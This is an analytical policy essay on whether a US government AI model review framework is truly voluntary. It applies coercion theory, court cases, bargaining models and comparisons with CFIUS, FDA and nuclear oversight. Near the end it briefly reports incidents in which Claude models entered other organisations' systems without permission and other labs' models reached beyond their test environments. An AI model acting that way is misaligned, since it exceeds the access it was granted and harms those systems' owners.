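The contract law doctrine of economic duress is the test closest to Wertheimer's. It lets a party cancel a contract if the other side made an improper threat that left the first party no reasonable alternative. A threat to do something lawful is usually acceptable, but it can be improper under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a widely cited summary of American contract law, if the resulting terms are unfair and the threatener is using its power for illegitimate ends.

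A developer could use this doctrine directly only if it had made a contract. Most promises in voluntary frameworks do not look like contracts, and cancelling them might not help. If a court released Anthropic from its June commitments, the Commerce Department could require a licence again, unless the court also found that requirement unlawful.

The cases on informal government pressure look more promising because they concern officials who influence companies without a formal order. *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) involved a Rhode Island commission that told distributors which books and magazines it found objectionable. The commission could recommend prosecutions but could not punish anyone itself. One distributor, Silverstein, stopped selling the listed titles. In the extract in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, the Supreme Court accepted that refusing to cooperate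 "would have violated no law", but held that his compliance "was not voluntary" because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. It said she told Lloyd's executives that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue if it plausibly alleged conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

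NRA v. Vullo resembles the example of the inspector who offers to overlook the rats. Some of the NRA's insurance policies did break state law, but the Court held that this did not protect Vullo. It also made no difference whether Lloyd's saw her proposal "as a threat or as an inducement", so the ruling avoids much of the philosophical dispute about baselines. The Court did not find that Vullo had coerced anyone, because at that stage it had to assume that the allegations were true.

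Several appeals courts have used four factors to tell coercion from persuasion (Congressional Research Service, 2024): the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. A polite request can therefore be a threat if it comes from someone with enough power. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the four factors are only "guideposts", according to SCOTUSblog.

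These rulings apply directly to an AI developer only if officials want to punish or suppress speech, for example by threatening a company because it criticised the Pentagon or because they dislike its model's political answers. If officials want to prevent hacking, the rulings are useful only by analogy, unless a court accepts that releasing a model is itself speech.

*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) is a more distant analogy. Congress had expanded Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes, jointly funded by the federal government and the states. A state that refused the expansion risked losing all its existing federal Medicaid money, which could exceed 10% of its budget. Seven justices found this threat unconstitutionally coercive, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". In 1987 the Court had allowed Congress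 to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because those states could afford to refuse.

The 2012 decision protects states, which have their own powers under the Constitution, so a company could not rely on it, but Roberts's reasoning is still helpful. He thought Congress could attach conditions to the new Medicaid money but could not threaten the money states already received. A developer similarly loses more when the government withdraws a product customers already use than when it delays a new one.

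### The case against calling participation voluntary

Commentators have used both the June order and OpenAI's staged release to argue that the government's framework is not really voluntary. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, goes further and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the administration. The argument has four premises:

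1. The government can take a released model off the market.
2. It has done so.
3. Developers know this when the government asks them to join.
4. Refusing is therefore too costly to be a real option.

The conclusion is that developers do not join voluntarily.

Even an unlawful threat can coerce a company that finds it credible and has to obey while it waits for a court. If the June order was unlawful, the claim that the government can withdraw a model needs only a small change, because the government can still keep a model off the market long enough to do the company serious damage.

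A better objection to using the June case as a precedent is that the government acted against one company, after a report of a jailbreak, and before the voluntary review existed. Nobody has lost a product for declining to join a framework. But the order may have been a response to the company's attitude as well as the model's safety. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The case is good evidence that the government will act against a developer that rejects an urgent request about a released model, but much weaker evidence that it would punish one for declining a routine review.

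Officials have since made the connection themselves, first Kessler in his July testimony and then Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in an October interview with The Information. Michael is also a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with developers and their incident reporting.

The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents Michael's remarks as a vow to use export controls and other powers against uncooperative companies. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that interviewers asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. As proof that the government would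 act, he said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

Stan directly quotes only one sentence from Michael about enforcement, and it is milder than the headlines. Michael said people could count on the administration to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". A "real issue" sounds like a dangerous model rather than a company that declines an invitation, so this is closer to a warning than a threat. But he also agreed that the controls were a suitable way to keep companies in line, and his example was a company that had refused a request. His remarks are good evidence of a standing threat against developers that defy the government over a specific danger. Kessler's testimony is better evidence of a threat against those that merely stay out of the review, and it carries more weight because Kessler runs the bureau that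 issues the controls.

Developers almost certainly knew about all this, but knowing about a threat is different from acting because of it. The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI "took note" of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very likely true, but it does not establish why OpenAI agreed to limit its launch. On Nozick's account, an agreement is coerced only if fear of the consequence is part of the reason for agreeing. It need not be the main reason, so a company cannot prove that it acted freely by pointing to another benefit of joining.

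The claim that refusal is too harmful to a company depends on what would happen if it refused, and there is little evidence about that. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Joint Commitment in September, and neither is known to have suffered for it. A company may still have a reasonable choice if the loss it risks is large but very unlikely.

Refusal may have serious consequences, but lawful regulation influences almost every business decision. A restaurant may join a hygiene scheme partly because inspectors can close its kitchen, and a bank may consult its supervisor before launching a product because the supervisor can fine it later. Few people would say that either was coerced. Wertheimer makes a similar point about plea bargaining. A prosecutor may tell a defendant to plead guilty to a lesser charge or stand trial for a capital crime. The defendant faces a terrible alternative, but Wertheimer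 does not think the prosecutor is proposing to leave him worse off than he is entitled to be, since the state has the right to try him.

Michael described the administration's approach in similar terms in September. In BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*, he rejected the European approach of regulating AI in advance. He preferred to let companies develop products and have the government enforce existing laws when something goes wrong. On this view, taking a dangerous model off the market is ordinary enforcement, and developers remain free to accept or decline a review beforehand.

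A threat, however severe, makes an agreement involuntary in Wertheimer's sense only if the government has no right to carry it out. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, which weakens its claim that the framework is voluntary in name only. The comparison with ordinary regulation has limits, however, because in June Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no hearing, whereas a restaurant owner can usually read the hygiene rules and a defendant who rejects a plea bargain gets a trial.

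The objection therefore succeeds only if the government withdraws models because they are dangerous, whether or not their developers cooperate. A developer with a safe model could then decline the review without fear of withdrawal. If declining can lead to export controls, as Kessler suggested, the developer is like the owner whose clean kitchen will close unless she joins the training scheme.

### Three agreements compared

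No law required any of the companies below to make these agreements. The agreements differ in whether the companies had a real alternative and whether the government wronged them.

| Agreement | No legal duty to agree | A real alternative | No wrongful pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Yes | Probably not | Disputed |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 | Yes | Unclear | Probably, since no threat is established |
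| The Joint Commitment | Yes | Yes for most, less clear for Anthropic | Yes, on the available evidence |

Anthropic was free to refuse to make promises on 30 June, but the licence requirement would probably have stayed in force. It could have sold its older models and gone to court, but it had no assurance of a quick ruling. For a company competing to offer the best model, that was probably not a reasonable alternative.

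Whether the pressure was wrongful depends on the baseline. Fable 5 was already offline, so the department was offering to make Anthropic better off than it had been the day before. Compared with early June, when the model was on sale, the department was threatening to prolong a loss it had caused. An inspector who offers to reopen a kitchen on certain conditions is in the same position, and whether his pressure is wrongful depends on whether he was right to close it.

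Some of Anthropic's commitments are also easier than others to justify by the reason the government gave for the order. Requiring the company to fix the flaw in Fable 5 was like requiring the restaurant owner to get rid of the rats. Once the new classifier blocked the reported technique, the original danger no longer explained why Anthropic also had to cooperate on protocols for future models. Of everything the company agreed to, that commitment is the hardest to justify by the government's stated reason, though it is easier to defend than a demand to stop criticising the Pentagon because it still concerned safety.

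Anthropic may have wanted to do some of these things anyway, since it had long worked with government testers. That would not rule out coercion on Nozick's account, because wanting its products back need only have been part of its reason.

Even if the government did coerce Anthropic, that alone would not entitle the company to ignore its promises. Wertheimer discusses a prisoner who confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may exclude the confession, but the accomplices he names may still blame him for betraying them. Similarly, a court might decide that the government could not hold Anthropic to its promise to report serious jailbreaks, but people put at risk by a jailbreak could still blame the company for not reporting it.

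OpenAI's case is harder to judge because the government only made a request. Sam Altman announced the limited launch as "Bad news", according to the Center for American Progress, and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. The request clearly changed what OpenAI did, but that doesn't show the agreement was involuntary, because the government may have persuaded the company.

The four factors from the speech cases give mixed support for a finding of coercion. The known wording was polite, and no reliable account mentions a threatened consequence. The two White House offices that made the request could not require an export licence. That carries limited weight, because the Rhode Island commission could not punish anyone either, and the Commerce Department belonged to the same administration and had just used its powers against OpenAI's closest rival. If Lutnick did call Altman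 to warn him against releasing the model without approval, as Techopedia reported, the case for coercion is much stronger.

Without such a call, OpenAI might have felt threatened although nobody had threatened it. Nozick also considered deterrence, in which someone arranges for an action to have bad consequences and lets others see this, without threatening them directly. The handout suggests that a person deterred this way could complain of being forced if the other party had arranged the consequences to prevent the action. There is no evidence that officials took Fable 5 offline to influence OpenAI. The best reading is that the government had made OpenAI afraid by the time it agreed, but may not have intended to exploit that fear.

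The Joint Commitment has the strongest case for being called voluntary, since one of the signatories reportedly wrote it and two large companies declined to sign. But it may not have been equally voluntary for every signatory. Anthropic had more reason than Google or Nvidia to worry about refusing, because it still faced the possible return of the licence requirement. There is no evidence that anyone used that possibility to pressure Anthropic.

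Michael gave his interview almost three weeks after the signing, so his remarks cannot have influenced the decision to sign. They could affect what the signatories do as the first deadlines approach, because Michael, the official responsible for relations with developers, has now endorsed using export controls to make developers comply. A company that signed freely in September may find it harder to leave.

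## How does the threat of withdrawal change a company's decision to join?

On the day Trump signed the June order, WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) advised AI developers that they had to decide "whether, when and on what terms" to take part in the review. A developer must weigh a delay and some loss of secrecy against the chance that officials will take its product off the market. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1990s, mostly for factories that agree to cut pollution while a legislature considers forcing them to.

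### Why both sides may prefer an agreement to a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents one of the best-known models of how a threat affects a firm's decision to join a voluntary agreement. The firm wants to spend as little as possible on cleanup, while the regulator wants the level of cleanup that most benefits the public after subtracting its cost. If they cannot agree, the legislature might pass a law.

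An example with invented figures shows why a regulator and a company can usually agree. Suppose a proposed law would make a factory remove 10 tonnes of a pollutant. Each tonne removed is worth $20 million to the public, but each costs the factory more than the last. Removing 5 tonnes costs $25 million, and removing 10 costs $100 million. The law has a 50% chance of passing, so without an agreement the factory will pay either $100 million or nothing, an average of $50 million. If it agrees to remove 5 tonnes instead, it will pay a certain $25 million. The regulator also gains, because the agreement brings the public a net benefit of $75 million, compared with an average of $50 million from the proposed law.

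The company and the regulator both do better because a moderate reduction avoids the last tonnes, which are the most expensive to cut. The regulator also saves the effort of getting a law passed.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, show that each side's alternative limits what it will accept. In the example, the factory would agree to remove up to about 7.1 tonnes, and the regulator would accept anything above about 2.9. Where they settle within that range depends on their bargaining power. If the law's chance of passing rises to 80%, the range moves up to between 5.5 and 8.9 tonnes. A stronger threat therefore tends to produce a bigger promise, as Segerson and Miceli also found in the working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). But the two ranges overlap, so a factory that bargains well under the stronger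 threat may promise less than one that bargains badly under the weaker threat.

Anthropic bargained from a weak position in June 2026. It lost sales every day its product was offline, while the Commerce Department lost little by waiting. The company eventually promised more than the executive order called for.

A firm can also act before anyone negotiates with it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who must pay to organise a campaign for stricter rules, and firms that cut pollution just enough that the campaign isn't worth the money. The paper found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms released less of them as membership of conservation groups grew.

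Such early action does not always help the public. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, when a firm cleans up a little on its own, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one, so the firm can negotiate a weaker agreement. The Joint Commitment may have had a similar effect if, as reported, one of the companies drafted it. But its text allows for later legislation, so the signatories were not openly trying to prevent a law.

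These models also assume that the firm gets something definite in return for joining. Fleckinger and Glachant treat the regulator's promise not to impose further rules as the main difference between a voluntary agreement and the good a firm does on its own. Executive Order 14409 contains no such promise.

### A rule for joining

Unlike a pollution law, which binds every factory, an export order can stop a single company's product overnight. A developer therefore has to consider how likely its own product is to be withdrawn, both if it joins a voluntary framework and if it stays out.

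If it stays out, its expected loss is the risk of withdrawal multiplied by what withdrawal would cost. If it joins, it pays the cost of joining and still faces whatever risk remains. Joining is cheaper when:

(risk outside − risk inside) × loss from withdrawal > cost of joining

The table applies this rule to two invented cases. In both, joining costs $200 million and withdrawal would cost $1 billion.

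| | Smaller threat | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of withdrawal if the company stays out | 30% | 60% |
| Risk of withdrawal if it joins | 5% | 45% |
| Value of the reduced risk | $250 million | $150 million |
| Cost of joining | $200 million | $200 million |
| Decision | Join | Decline |

The company facing the greater threat declines because joining would cost more than it would save in expected losses. The company expects to lose $600 million outside the framework and $650 million inside, including the cost of joining. At the same risks, it would join if withdrawal cost more than about $1.33 billion. But if joining did not reduce the risk of withdrawal at all, the company would decline no matter how much it stood to lose.

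Officials can therefore attract companies by raising the risk of government action against those that stay out or by lowering it for those that join. Jeffrey Kessler's warning in July to companies that bypass the review raised the risk of staying out. To lower the risk for members, the government would have to give up some of its freedom to act against them.

No developer can fill in these figures with much confidence, because it has only one withdrawal to learn from.

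### When a greater threat produces less voluntary action

Segerson (2018) reports in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* that some scholars think voluntary programmes work best when backed by a strong threat. The joining rule gives one reason to doubt that this is always true. Lyon and Maxwell (2004) give another in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*: a stronger threat can mean that companies have to give up more for protection.

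In their model, an industry can clean up voluntarily to persuade an environmental group not to campaign for a law. The more likely a campaign is to succeed, the more the industry has to do to prevent it. The figures below come from putting invented numbers into their equations. The law would cost the industry $100 million, and a campaign would cost the group a tenth of what it would gain from the law.

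| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Cost of preventing the campaign | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $11 million | $15 million | Act |
| 50% | $64 million | $50 million | Do nothing |
| 90% | $79 million | $90 million | Act |

If the law has a 15% chance of passing, a modest effort by the industry is enough to keep the group from getting involved. At 50%, the industry would have to do 80% of what the law requires, so it prefers to risk the law passing. At 90%, it is better off doing slightly less than the law requires.

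The model describes an industry and its critics, and nobody has tested it on AI developers, but something similar could happen to them. Officials who grow more worried about frontier models may make more threats and also ask for longer reviews. A company that would have accepted a 30-day review might refuse the 90-day version in the May draft of the order.

### How much protection did Anthropic get?

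Anthropic lost Fable 5 three days after releasing it, although it had in effect already taken on the burdens of joining before the June order arrived. It had given officials early access to its models for nearly two years. Anthropic says it had also worked with several agencies as they developed the approach behind Executive Order 14409, and that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch.

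Cooperating with testing may have reduced Anthropic's risk of a withdrawal, and a single withdrawal cannot rule that out. But the reason for the order suggests that the protection was small. After release, researchers at another company found a narrow jailbreak, a kind of flaw that Anthropic thinks no developer can yet eliminate. Anthropic argued that holding every company to that standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right about jailbreaks, a company can pass every test before release and remain almost as exposed to withdrawal as one that took none.

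Another developer might reasonably expect better treatment, since officials distrusted Anthropic before anyone reported a jailbreak. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when asked, and no order is known to have followed. If good relations with the White House spared OpenAI an order, joining the review would not by itself have protected Anthropic, and a company that relied on such relations could lose its protection if it later quarreled with the administration.

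Cooperation may have helped Anthropic by shortening the withdrawal, a benefit that the simple rule leaves out. CAISI, the government's testing centre, had already examined the original safeguards, so it did not have to start from scratch when it tested the new ones. If joining leaves the risk of withdrawal at 30% but halves the loss from $1 billion to $500 million, the company's expected loss still falls by $150 million. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the earlier testing brought Fable 5 back any sooner.

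### Evidence, rewards and rivals

Giving the government early access to a model might raise a company's risk, because government testers may find a flaw that officials then cite in an order restricting the model. The June order, as printed in the Federal Register, calls for limits on how officials may use a model, but it does not specify whether those limits would stop the Commerce Department from using test results to justify export controls.

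However, staying out does not keep flaws secret. Amazon found the one in Fable 5 without help from government testers. If testers find a flaw before release, the company will probably face a delay, which is usually less damaging than a withdrawal after customers depend on the product. Early testing therefore helps a company whose flaws would have been found anyway. A company whose flaws might have stayed hidden has less reason to join, which is unfortunate because the government would learn the most from testing its model.

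Disclosure has not always led to withdrawal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. No export order is known to have followed any of these reports, although California used OpenAI's incidents in its lawsuit.

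Joining also has benefits. Trusted partners who receive a model early may become paying customers, a completed review may reassure others, and regular contact with officials may make misunderstandings less likely. If these benefits were worth $100 million to the company facing the greater threat in the earlier example, its net cost of joining would fall to $100 million. Joining would then be worthwhile, even though the company's risk of withdrawal had not changed.

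Governments can deliberately reward companies for joining. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the rules of one voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme, which offered companies that joined "no relief from normal enforcement attention". But under a later programme, the agency offered members less frequent reporting and faster reviews of some permits. The June order offers no comparable relief.

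A company's decision also depends on its rivals. A company that waits for the review alone may lose customers to competitors who release sooner, but if every leading developer waits, none falls behind the others. Each might therefore do whatever it expects the others to do. But American companies cannot count on Chinese developers to wait.

Pollution agreements have a related problem. A factory that stays out may still benefit if the others' promises prevent a law. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint target to avoid a tax, and finds that some firms still have reason to join. Free-riding should be less tempting when the government can punish one company at a time, since an outsider stays exposed however well its rivals behave. The export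 threat has this advantage over the threat of a general law, provided that officials treat members better.

Companies that negotiate jointly may not have equal influence. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, concluded that the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines what an industry and its regulator agree on. The signatories of the Joint Commitment are writing shared standards, so one determined company could similarly shape them.

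### A government that cannot bind itself

A company would have good reason to doubt officials who promised that joining would protect its product from withdrawal. Once the company has handed over its model and accepted a delay, the government already has most of what it wanted, and a new danger or a new Commerce Secretary could lead officials to change their minds. In its June letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department reserved the right to act again if circumstances changed.

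This doubt also hurts the government, because it can keep companies from joining. Suppose officials intend to cut a member's risk from 30% to 5%, but the company believes it will fall only to 15%. With the costs used earlier, the company values the protection at $150 million instead of $250 million and stays out. Officials would do better to make their promise more believable, for example through a safe harbour in law, than to make staying out more dangerous. But a promise that protected a company whatever its model did would be reckless.

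Companies also have trouble making their promises credible to governments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which gave officials some reason to want leverage over the company that did not depend on its promises.

### Sanctions between persuasion and shutdown

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid, which makes threats depend more closely on how a company behaves. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves up through civil and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

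Severe sanctions help a regulator persuade companies, because a company knows where continued resistance will lead. But the regulator also needs sanctions between persuasion and shutdown. An agency that can only talk or shut a company down will rarely choose a shutdown for an ordinary failing, since it would look excessive and hurt innocent customers. Companies know this and can ignore the agency's requests on smaller matters. When the agency does act, its response is likely to be too severe.

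In June the administration went from phone calls to a worldwide licence requirement in one day. It then restored access in two steps, which suggests that intermediate measures were possible. For example, the Commerce Department might have written a letter covering only the countries whose intelligence services it feared, which would also have been easier to defend in court. It had fewer options for dealing with the jailbreak itself, because no federal statute sets safety standards for frontier models that an agency could enforce with a modest fine.

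Intermediate sanctions would also make joining more attractive. If a cooperative company's model had a flaw, officials could issue a warning and set a deadline for fixing it. They would withdraw a product only if a company refused to fix a serious flaw. This would lower members' risk of losing their products without raising the risk for companies outside the framework.

To choose the right step, officials need a way to judge how serious a problem is. Anthropic has been drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As Anthropic describes the proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if:

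- it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools do not;
- it works for many kinds of attack;
- an attacker needs little skill or effort to use it; and
- the technique is easy to find.

Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If that is true, the reported jailbreak would score low on the first criterion and would hardly justify a shutdown. But the companies would benefit from a scale that produces low scores, so officials would need to test such claims themselves.

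A dangerous release may also leave too little time for gradual escalation. If a jailbreak let thousands of people attack hospitals or power grids, it would be irresponsible for a government to start with a warning letter. If the model were open-weight, nobody could recall it, so the government might have no later step to take.

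## How have voluntary regimes in other industries worked when the state could step in?

Regulators in other industries have had decades to develop steps between persuasion and shutdown. Foreign investors, plant breeders, food companies, nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers have taken part in voluntary schemes. The government's power over those who stayed out, or who joined and did little, has ranged from almost none to undoing a purchase by presidential order.

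### Foreign investment and the value of a clearance

A foreign company that buys an American one can usually choose whether to tell the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) about the deal. The committee is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that looks for risks to national security. The buyer can file either a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which leads to a review of up to 45 days and sometimes an investigation of up to 45 more.

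If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate conditions, such as limits on who may see sensitive data. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The president can block a purchase or, if it has already gone through, order the buyer to sell.

A buyer that never files stays exposed to such an order, because the committee can review a completed deal on its own initiative. If the buyer files and gets clearance, it has a safe harbour, which means the government will not review the deal again unless, for example, it discovers that the buyer gave it false information or seriously broke the conditions. Neither Trump's June order on AI nor the letter that let Anthropic's models back on sale offers developers similar protection.

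In its report on 2025, CFIUS counted 347 filings and said it had cleared 67% of deals within the first 30 or 45 days. That figure excludes lapses in government funding, which stopped the clock on active cases for more than 120 days in total. A company that relies on a government review therefore also needs the government to have the staff to finish it.

Presidents rarely use their power. From 2016 to 2025 they made nine decisions on 2,263 notices, or about one for every 250. The threat of a decision affects more deals than the decisions themselves. In 2025 the president ruled on two deals, while buyers abandoned seven others after the committee found no way to remove the risk or proposed conditions they would not accept. The committee cleared another 15 notices with conditions.

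Nobody knows what share of eligible buyers file. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of unreported deals that might have fallen within its powers. It looked into 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine cases. Most buyers who don't file therefore never hear from the committee, presumably because their deals are harmless. Buyers whose deals might raise concerns have good reason to file, since a forced sale can cost far more than a few months' delay.

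Congress decided in 2018 that this incentive was not enough for the most sensitive deals. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act led to mandatory filing for some investments in companies that make critical technologies and some that give a foreign government a substantial interest. Of the 140 declarations the committee assessed in 2025, 51 were mandatory. The committee's definition of critical technologies includes any emerging technology controlled under section 4817. That section is one of the two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, and if the department formally listed frontier models under it, some foreign investors in their developers might have to file.

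A company that loses a deal can get some help from the courts. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, without first asking for clearance. The committee stopped the construction, and President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls sued, although the statute bars courts from reviewing the president's order.

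The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2014 that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The court found that it could not review Obama's decision but could review the procedure that led to it (Ropes & Gray, 2014). It held that the government should have told Ralls what it was doing, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The judges sent the case back so that Ralls could have that opportunity (Justia, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments*, 2014). They did not give Ralls the right to keep the wind farms, and the parties settled the following year.

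The Ralls ruling would help a developer that received a letter like Anthropic's. The export control statute also restricts judicial review, and Anthropic complained that officials had given it no specific details of the problem. But Ralls owned the companies it had to sell, whereas courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so a developer would probably have to argue that the order also destroyed its business with Americans. A court might also let officials act first in an emergency and hear the company's objections afterwards.

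The committee's safe harbour would be harder to copy for AI. When the committee clears a purchase, it already knows who the buyer is and what the buyer will own, but people may discover what an AI model can do only after its release, as the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. The committee's statistics measure how it handles cases, so they cannot show how much espionage or sabotage its reviews prevented.

### A food safety review that almost everyone joins

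The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a voluntary review that looks more like the one in the June order, because it takes place before a new product is released. A company that engineers a new soybean can consult the agency before selling food made from it. FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* describes the steps. The developer may first meet officials to discuss what data they will want. It then does its own safety assessment and sends them a summary. Officials check, for instance, whether the food contains a new toxin or allergen and whether it differs nutritionally from the ordinary crop.

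If officials are satisfied, the agency writes to the developer that it has no further questions. It also reminds the developer that it is still legally responsible for the safety of its food, so the review gives no safe harbour. The agency keeps a public list of completed consultations. The AI review is much less open, since neither the government nor a developer has to disclose that a model went through it.

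The agency can act against unsafe food on the market, whether or not the developer consulted it. Some ingredients also need its approval before sale, and Agriculture in the Classroom's *New Plant Variety Background* explains that a consultation is one way for a developer to check whether its new plant contains any. A company that skips the consultation therefore risks breaking the law by accident.

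The FDA says that developers of genetically engineered plants "routinely participate" in its consultations. It completed the first in 1994 and had completed 184 by April 2019, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program and Revises Guidance* (2019). In 2001 the FDA proposed making notification compulsory but never completed the rule, and developers continued to consult it. Their trade association, BIO (2017), said that the process had worked well and that its members did not find the information requests too burdensome, although it wanted faster reviews.

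This is the clearest example of de facto licensing among the five regimes. The agency says in its guidance that it "anticipates" a consultation before a company commercialises a new engineered plant. Food manufacturers and grain traders probably expect one too, since few would want to be the first to buy a crop whose developer had not consulted the regulator. The system has nonetheless stayed predictable because FDA (1997) set out the procedure in public guidance, which developers can read in advance.

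The FDA has also adjusted its review to the risk. Under its voluntary 2024 guidance on genome-edited plants, developers whose plants might raise safety questions can go through a full consultation, while those with simpler products can meet with the agency without a formal evaluation. The AI order, by contrast, has a single threshold based on cyber ability.

It is much harder to tell whether the consultations have made food safer. The number of completed reviews measures only participation, and because almost every developer takes part, there is no sizeable group of unreviewed crops to compare with the rest. The agency also works from the developer's own data, so it could miss a problem that the developer missed or left out. CAISI has an advantage here because it tests AI models itself.

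But a review before release can settle more about a food than about an AI model. A soybean does not become allergenic because a customer cooks it in a new way, whereas users constantly look for new ways around a model's safeguards.

### Recalls that companies call voluntary

Food recalls are a closer parallel to the withdrawal of Fable 5, because they involve products people are already using. Companies carry out nearly all of them without a formal order, and press releases call them voluntary. But since January 2011, the FDA has been able to order a recall of food that is reasonably likely to cause serious illness or death.

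By law, the agency must first give the company a chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution, and must offer it an informal hearing within two days. The agency can order the recall only after these steps. Officials followed the first part of this sequence with Anthropic in June, but no law required them to offer a hearing afterwards.

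Companies carried out more than 1,500 food recalls between October 2012 and May 2015, none of them ordered by the FDA, according to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. In 2013 the FDA sent formal warnings to two companies, a maker of pet treats and a maker of dietary supplements, and both then recalled their products. The agency issued its first recall order in April 2018, seven years after it gained the power to order food recalls, when the supplement company Triangle Pharmanaturals refused to recall kratom capsules contaminated with salmonella.

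Before 2011, the agency could order a recall only of infant formula, but companies still recalled other food voluntarily. They already had to worry about lawsuits from sick customers, damage to their brands, and the agency's older power to ask a court to let it seize unsafe food. The figures above therefore may not show that a threat works best when officials rarely carry it out. The new power to order other food recalls may have mattered mainly for the few companies that would otherwise have refused.

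Companies can also be slow to start recalls, even when the rate of voluntary recalls is high. The inspector general examined 30 recalls and found that companies took an average of 57 days to begin after the agency learned of the danger. The sample was not random, so the typical delay may be shorter. Still, an agency that prefers persuasion may rely on it for too long. The Commerce Department may have made the opposite mistake by giving Anthropic at most 90 minutes.

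The comparison with AI works better for models that a company hosts than for open-weight models. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours, faster than any supermarket could clear its shelves, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Danger is also easier to establish in food. A laboratory can test a capsule for salmonella, and everyone accepts that salmonella is dangerous, whereas Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the reported jailbreak was dangerous.

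### Nuclear utilities and the regulator behind them

The American nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate in response to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that the industry's leaders formed the institute within six months. It evaluates plants, helps train their staff, analyses what goes wrong and assists plants that need help. Wallace also reports that the accident hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it, as the industry cancelled 100 planned plants and the government issued no new licence for 32 years.

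Every utility could therefore see that another company's carelessness might ruin it. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament. It describes a surprisingly successful system of self-regulation, in which utilities held one another to a shared idea of good practice.

They also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind them, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice shown the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. A utility that ignored the institute's advice risked an NRC inspection guided by the institute's findings.

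Insurance adds to the pressure. American nuclear operators share liability for one another's accidents. Devanney, a blogger who rates the institute far above the commission, argues that a plant outside the institute would be nearly impossible to insure. If he is right, membership is voluntary only in the sense that no law requires it.

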